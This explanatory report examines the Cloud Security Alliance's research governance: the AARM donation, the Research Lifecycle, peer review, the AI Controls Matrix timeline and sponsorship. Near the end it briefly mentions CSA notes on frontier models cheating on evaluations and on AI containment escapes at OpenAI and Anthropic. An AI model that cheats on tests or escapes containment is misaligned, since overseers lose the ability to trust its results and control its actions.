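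The developer of a specification can chair its working group. Herman Errico developed Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) through product research at Vanta, a compliance software company. AARM is a specification for software that checks an AI agent's actions before they happen and can block, change or delay them. When Vanta gave AARM to the CSAI Foundation in April 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) announced that Errico would continue to lead the work as chair of its working group. CSA made a similar arrangement with Josh Woodruff, founder of MassiveScale.AI, who agreed to transfer stewardship of his Agentic Trust Framework and continue leading its development.

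Keeping a founder has advantages, since nobody knows the specification better and a new chair might let it drift. Errico also no longer leads alone. By November 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page listed him as one of four co-chairs, with Buker as the analyst. But CSA announced him as leader along with the gift, whereas members of the Quantum-Safe Security group had a choice of candidates.

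Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, counted 42 companies with products in this area. Three of them, Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal, had earned "Conformant" status, which he wants buyers to rely on when they choose a product. To earn it, a company must meet the technical requirements, have a product in use by customers, hold a recognised security certification and take an active part in the AARM community. The working group, which Errico described as having more than 40 companies, reviews every application. Members could therefore end up judging their competitors, and he did not mention a rule requiring them to step aside.

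Vanta also has an interest, because the certifications that count towards Conformant status include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which companies use compliance software like Vanta's to obtain. The effect may be small, as many large customers already ask for these certifications. Errico argued for the donation by saying that implementers, buyers and competitors all have to believe a specification will stay neutral, which requires a permanent, neutral governing body.

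CSA's *AARM* post describes creating a "vendor-neutral place" for the industry to agree on concepts and guidance. Its *CSA Research* page describes all of its research as "vendor-neutral and consensus driven" and the work of expert volunteers. The claim of neutrality has some merit, because papers have dozens of reviewers from different companies, and rivals would probably object to one that favoured a single product. Consensus offers less protection where vendors share an interest, such as persuading companies that they need a new kind of security product.

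CSA does not appear to have published a conflict-of-interest rule for working group volunteers or co-chairs. *Core Security Responsibilities* lists its contributors without their employers. It omits, for example, that Jerry Huang, one of the lead authors, was an engineering fellow at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, which CSA mentioned in an article about the draft. The Cloud Controls Matrix group had at least a partial safeguard in 2022, when its co-chairs represented auditors, cloud providers and cloud customers. CSA's lists of co-chairs for the AI groups show no such division.

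## How does a draft become a CSA publication?

CSA takes its publications through six stages, which it calls the Research Lifecycle: proposal, approval, execution, peer review, publication and dissemination. On CSA's timetable, a paper takes 8 to 24 months from idea to release. Anyone can comment on the draft during peer review, but CSA's own research team gives final approval. The process doesn't cover translations, and some of CSA's short notes on AI incidents come out too soon after the events to have gone through every stage.

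### The six stages

CSA introduced the lifecycle in March 2014 to standardise its research and make the work easier for volunteers and staff, according to its announcement, *CSA Announces the Newly Created Research Lifecycle* (2014). It published the current version, *CSA Research Lifecycle*, on 28 May 2026.

| Stage | Who acts | What they deliver | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Anyone with an idea, CSA's research and executive teams, the relevant working group | Roadmap | 1–4 months |
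| Approval | Working group members, CSA's advisory groups | Accepted charter and project plan | 1–4 months |
| Execution | Appointed leaders and volunteers | Initial draft | 4–12 months |
| Peer review | The working group, advisory councils, the public | Final draft | 1–3 months |
| Publication | CSA's design, research and publicity staff | Finished publication and communication plan | 1 month |
| Dissemination | CSA's marketing and publicity staff, with help from volunteers and sponsors | Publicity and a review of how the paper did | Ongoing |

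The five stages before dissemination should take 8 to 24 months in total if each starts only after the previous one ends. In practice, the timetable is a rough guide. Four months before CSA published its paper on model risk management, it was still unclear who would lead it, yet drafting, review and publication should take at least six months. The volunteers either had a head start or worked faster than CSA expects.

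CSA's research and executive teams vet each proposal, and the relevant working group reviews it. CSA sometimes also consults outside parties, such as standards bodies or its corporate members. It says the working group chooses proposals by consensus, but does not say what happens if the group and the executives disagree.

The group then writes or updates its charter and project plan, and CSA's advisory groups decide whether to approve them. This is the clearest point where people outside the group can stop a project. CSA doesn't name the advisory groups here, so it is unclear whether they include the AI Safety Initiative's leadership councils.

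Execution is the longest stage. CSA calls for contributors, assigns roles, and sets up the mailing list and shared workspace. The volunteers write the draft and prepare a list of highlights for CSA's membership, marketing and publicity staff.

After peer review, the text goes to CSA's designers for copyediting and formatting, about three weeks before release. "Research" then gives the final review and approval. CSA does not define the term, but it presumably means the staff department that employs the research analysts.

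CSA's members get the paper at least a week before everyone else. CSA doesn't specify whether this applies to all individual members or only to the companies that pay. An older CSA web page about the publication stage listed early access before final approval, which would have let members see a text that CSA could still change. The 2026 version of the page puts approval first.

After releasing a paper, CSA promotes it through webinars, talks and social media, credits the volunteers, and checks its analytics to decide whether to revise it. Analytics can show how many people downloaded a paper, but not reliably whether its advice worked.

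### How peer review works

The working group reads the draft first, then CSA's advisory councils, then the public. CSA then allows at least a week to compile the comments, discuss them and revise the text. That minimum is very short for a long document, but an older CSA page showed no separate revision period at all.

In 2014 the community typically had a month to comment. The current stage takes one to three months, which must cover all three rounds of review and the revision, so CSA no longer sets a minimum for the public round. If a group finished the stage in one month, the three sets of readers would have about three weeks in total.

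CSA posts each draft on its website with a closing date, and staff advertise some of them on Circle. In late summer 2025, CSA's *Contribute to CSA Research* page listed at least five open drafts, three of which were due to close on 28 or 29 August. CSA has occasionally asked for comments at an earlier stage, as it did in 2023 with the outline of the fifth edition of its cloud security guidance.

CSA mostly wants reviewers to check substance. On its *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping* page, it asked them to test whether the links between the AICM and the international standard were accurate, complete and applicable. In *AICM Mapping to BSI AI C4 Catalogue Open 4 Public Peer Review* (2025), an invitation to review a similar mapping to a German government catalogue, it asked whether the two documents aligned and where there were gaps. For an earlier document in twelve parts, it told reviewers to choose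 the parts they knew about and not to correct the grammar.

Letting reviewers choose which parts to read makes good use of specialists, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the whole document. This matters most for a catalogue such as the Cloud Security Alliance's draft *AICM Auditing Guidelines*, which set out auditing steps for 243 controls and addressed five kinds of organisation. Even if only some controls applied to each kind, a reviewer could have checked only a small part of the draft in an evening.

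### How it differs from peer review at a journal

CSA's public reviewers volunteer, whereas a scientific journal's editor usually invites a few specialists to review a paper. CSA doesn't state which advisory council members read a draft in the earlier round, or whether they need to know the subject.

CSA says it will compile and deliberate on feedback, but the lifecycle doesn't commit it to replying to reviewers, publishing their comments or explaining why the authors rejected a suggestion. Journals differ on whether they publish reviewers' comments, but authors normally have to answer them. At FACETS, a Canadian open-access journal, an author who appeals against a rejection must respond point by point to all the comments from editors and reviewers.

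Some of CSA's reviews have been more open than this. Reviewers of the twelve-part document commented in shared Google Docs, where they could probably read each other's comments. But whether reviewers can do this depends on the tool CSA uses, and the comments may not stay available. After the review of the outline closed, CSA's *Security Guidance for Critical Areas of Focus in Cloud Computing v5* page showed only a notice that the period had ended and a promise of the final document.

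Journal reviewers usually can't block a paper either, since they advise and the editor decides. The more important difference is the editor's independence. The Council of Science Editors, a professional association, says in *2.5 Relations between Editors and Publishers, Sponsoring Societies, or Journal Owners* that editors should have "total responsibility, authority, and accountability" for a journal's scientific content, and that the journal's owner should not interfere in choosing or editing articles.

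CSA has no equivalent of this editor. Its staff help run the working group, approve the final text and promote it. They could presumably refuse to release a weak paper, but the lifecycle has no step for rejecting a draft after peer review and lists no grounds for doing so. It also doesn't specify what happens if a reviewer or a large part of the working group objects to the final version.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) calls its research "consensus driven", but its lifecycle requires consensus only for choosing proposals. The volunteers may well reach consensus on the text too, but CSA doesn't describe how anyone would confirm this.

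Still, CSA's method has real advantages for practical guidance. Dozens of security practitioners may notice impractical advice that two or three academics would miss.

### The AI Controls Matrix as an example

The AICM is the best-documented case of an AI publication going through the process:

- **21 March 2024:** the Cloud Security Alliance released the charter of the AI Controls group.
- **3 January 2025:** Bregkou (2025), in *CSA's AI Controls Matrix is waiting for Peer Review Comments!*, told members that the draft was open for public review.
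- **2 February 2025:** this was the closing date that the Cloud Security Alliance gave for the review.
- **9 July 2025:** the Cloud Security Alliance released version 1, and announced it the next day.
- **22 October 2025:** the guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls followed.
- **June 2026:** version 1.1 was out by the 26th, when Virtualization Review covered it.

CSA released the AICM almost 16 months after the group's charter. CSA allows 8 to 24 months for the whole lifecycle, including 6 to 16 months after the second stage, by the end of which a group should have an accepted charter. The AICM was therefore at the top of the range for the remaining stages. The comparison is approximate, because the group had begun meeting before CSA released the charter and the timetable is from a later version of the lifecycle.

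The delay seems to have come after the draft was written. The draft was ready for public review within nine and a half months of the charter, and CSA allows up to twelve months for execution alone. Going from public review to release then took more than six months, though all of peer review and publication should take two to four.

This was partly because CSA was writing several other documents to accompany the matrix. On 30 January 2025, three days before the review was due to close, Bregkou (2025) announced in *Call for Auditing Experts!! Contribute to the AI Controls Framework!* that work was starting on guidelines, self-assessment questions and mappings to other standards. At the launch in July, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) included the questionnaire and two of the mappings, and promised the ISO mappings for August. Public comments on the ISO 42001 mapping closed on the day of the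 launch announcement.

Starting the next phase early saved time but made the draft harder to change. If a reviewer had persuaded the group to reorganise the controls in the last days of the review, the volunteers would have had to redo some of the new work. By 25 February, CSA had put a complete mapping to the German catalogue out for comment, more than four months before it released the controls.

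Securosis, a security research firm that wrote an earlier edition of CSA's cloud guidance, argued in *Contribute to the Cloud Security Alliance Guidance* that pure community projects are often hard to manage and keep on schedule. So it had professional analysts and writers draft the guidance while the community commented.

The supporting documents took less time than the matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Implementation Guidelines* draft was open for comment until 6 August 2025, and the auditing guidelines draft until 3 September. CSA published both in *AICM Implementation & Auditing Guidelines (Frameworks)* (2025), 11 weeks after the first review closed and 7 weeks after the second. The auditing guidelines were released less than nine months after the first call for volunteers.

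The exact date the review of the matrix ended is unclear. Rempe (2025), in *AI Controls Matrix Peer Review*, was still asking for reviewers on 13 February, 11 days after the closing date, and an engineer at Broadcom offered to help. Rempe posted the same request on 6 March. Three days later an engineer at Experian replied that the link led to a notice that the review had ended. CSA may have extended the deadline, or the posts may have been routine publicity that nobody had updated. Either way, some people who wanted to comment probably missed their chance.

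#### What the reviewers changed

CSA does not appear to have published the number of comments on the AICM or a list of the resulting changes. In his launch article, Catteddu called the matrix "consensus-based" and the product of "collaborative industry input", but he gave no figures and no examples of a control that reviewers had improved. Readers can judge how productive the review was only by comparing the draft with the release.

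The changes in version 1.1 are easier to follow. Bregkou (2026) reported in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* that CSA added four controls and revised the wording to match version 4.1 of the Cloud Controls Matrix. CSA also updated the questionnaire, which now has 320 questions, and added a mapping to AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Bregkou thanked the people who had sent feedback on the first release, but she didn't link any change to their comments or mention a public review of the new version. Her announcement highlights the model security domain, but that domain's 13 controls date from version 1.

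The mappings show why published comments would be useful. For each of the 247 controls, CSA judged whether another standard covers it fully, partly or not at all. ISO 42001 fully covers 59% of them and AIUC-1 only 28%, but Bregkou rated both as having "High" alignment with the AICM. She explains that AIUC-1 deliberately leaves most of the missing controls to other standards.

She made the same point about the risk frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, but rated their alignment "Lower". The two cases differ, because the NIST frameworks fully cover only 7% of the controls. But the ratings depend heavily on judgement, and a reviewer could reasonably have asked CSA to defend them.

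### Sponsors and marketing

CSA's marketing and publicity staff receive a paper's highlights during execution, and CSA starts contacting them about the draft while the advisory councils review it. Sponsorship outreach is the last step of the peer review stage. CSA writes the sponsor a proposal detailing the agreement and works out the timing with the sponsor and the publicity team. It settles the sponsorship during publication, and the sponsor may later host events to promote the paper.

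Some of this is ordinary planning, since a publisher has to book webinars and prepare press releases in advance. Not every paper has a sponsor. CSA didn't name one in its press release for the AICM, for example.

CSA seeks sponsors after the public comments but before the final approval, so it may be negotiating with a company while the text can still change. Many potential sponsors sell products in the areas that CSA writes about. A sponsor could influence a paper without asking for anything improper, because staff who hoped to close a deal might be reluctant to keep a passage that made the sponsor's product look unnecessary. Many contributors also work for vendors, so the same commercial view could enter a paper through both contributors and staff.

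No evidence has emerged that a sponsor changed an AI working group's paper. The lifecycle gives sponsors no right to edit or approve a text, and CSA's research team makes the final decision. But CSA also receives the sponsors' money, and the lifecycle has no rule separating sponsorship negotiations from editorial decisions. It also doesn't specify whether sponsors may read a draft before release, and it doesn't require a paper to disclose what a sponsor paid for.

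CSA's claim of vendor neutrality is the closest thing it has to a safeguard against sponsor influence, but no procedure enforces it. Journals have more developed norms, partly because of their experience with drug companies. The Council of Science Editors' *2.4 Sponsor Roles and Responsibilities* covers sponsors' part in authorship, control over content and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

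### Publications that take another route

Local chapters and volunteers translate some of CSA's papers. On the download page for the Korean edition of Huang and Huang's *Core Security Responsibilities*, released in September 2024, CSA warns that the translated content "falls outside of the CSA Research Lifecycle". The original went through peer review, but CSA doesn't describe any check on the translation. The English version is therefore the safer source for the exact wording of a recommendation.

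CSA also has a site called Lab Space for projects that are not yet official. Research notes appear there frequently under the AI Safety Initiative's name. CSA does not appear to have explained who writes these notes or what review they go through, so it would be a mistake to cite them as the agreed view of a working group.

Short notes on AI news also appear among the longer papers in *CSA Research Publications*, the main list on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. One, *Every Frontier Model Cheated*, came out on 26 July 2026, five days after the UK's AI Security Institute reported the findings the note discusses. Another, *Four AI Escapes*, is about containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. CSA released it on 9 August, ten days after the end of the period it covers.

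CSA describes the lifecycle as the process "followed for all CSA research releases and publications". That can't be literally true of these two notes, since the peer review and publication stages should together take at least two months. Speed makes sense when security teams need to respond to an incident, and a note that took eight months would be useless to them. But the list doesn't distinguish a five-day note from a paper that had months of public review. A peer review page with a closing date is better evidence than a list entry that outsiders had a chance to comment.
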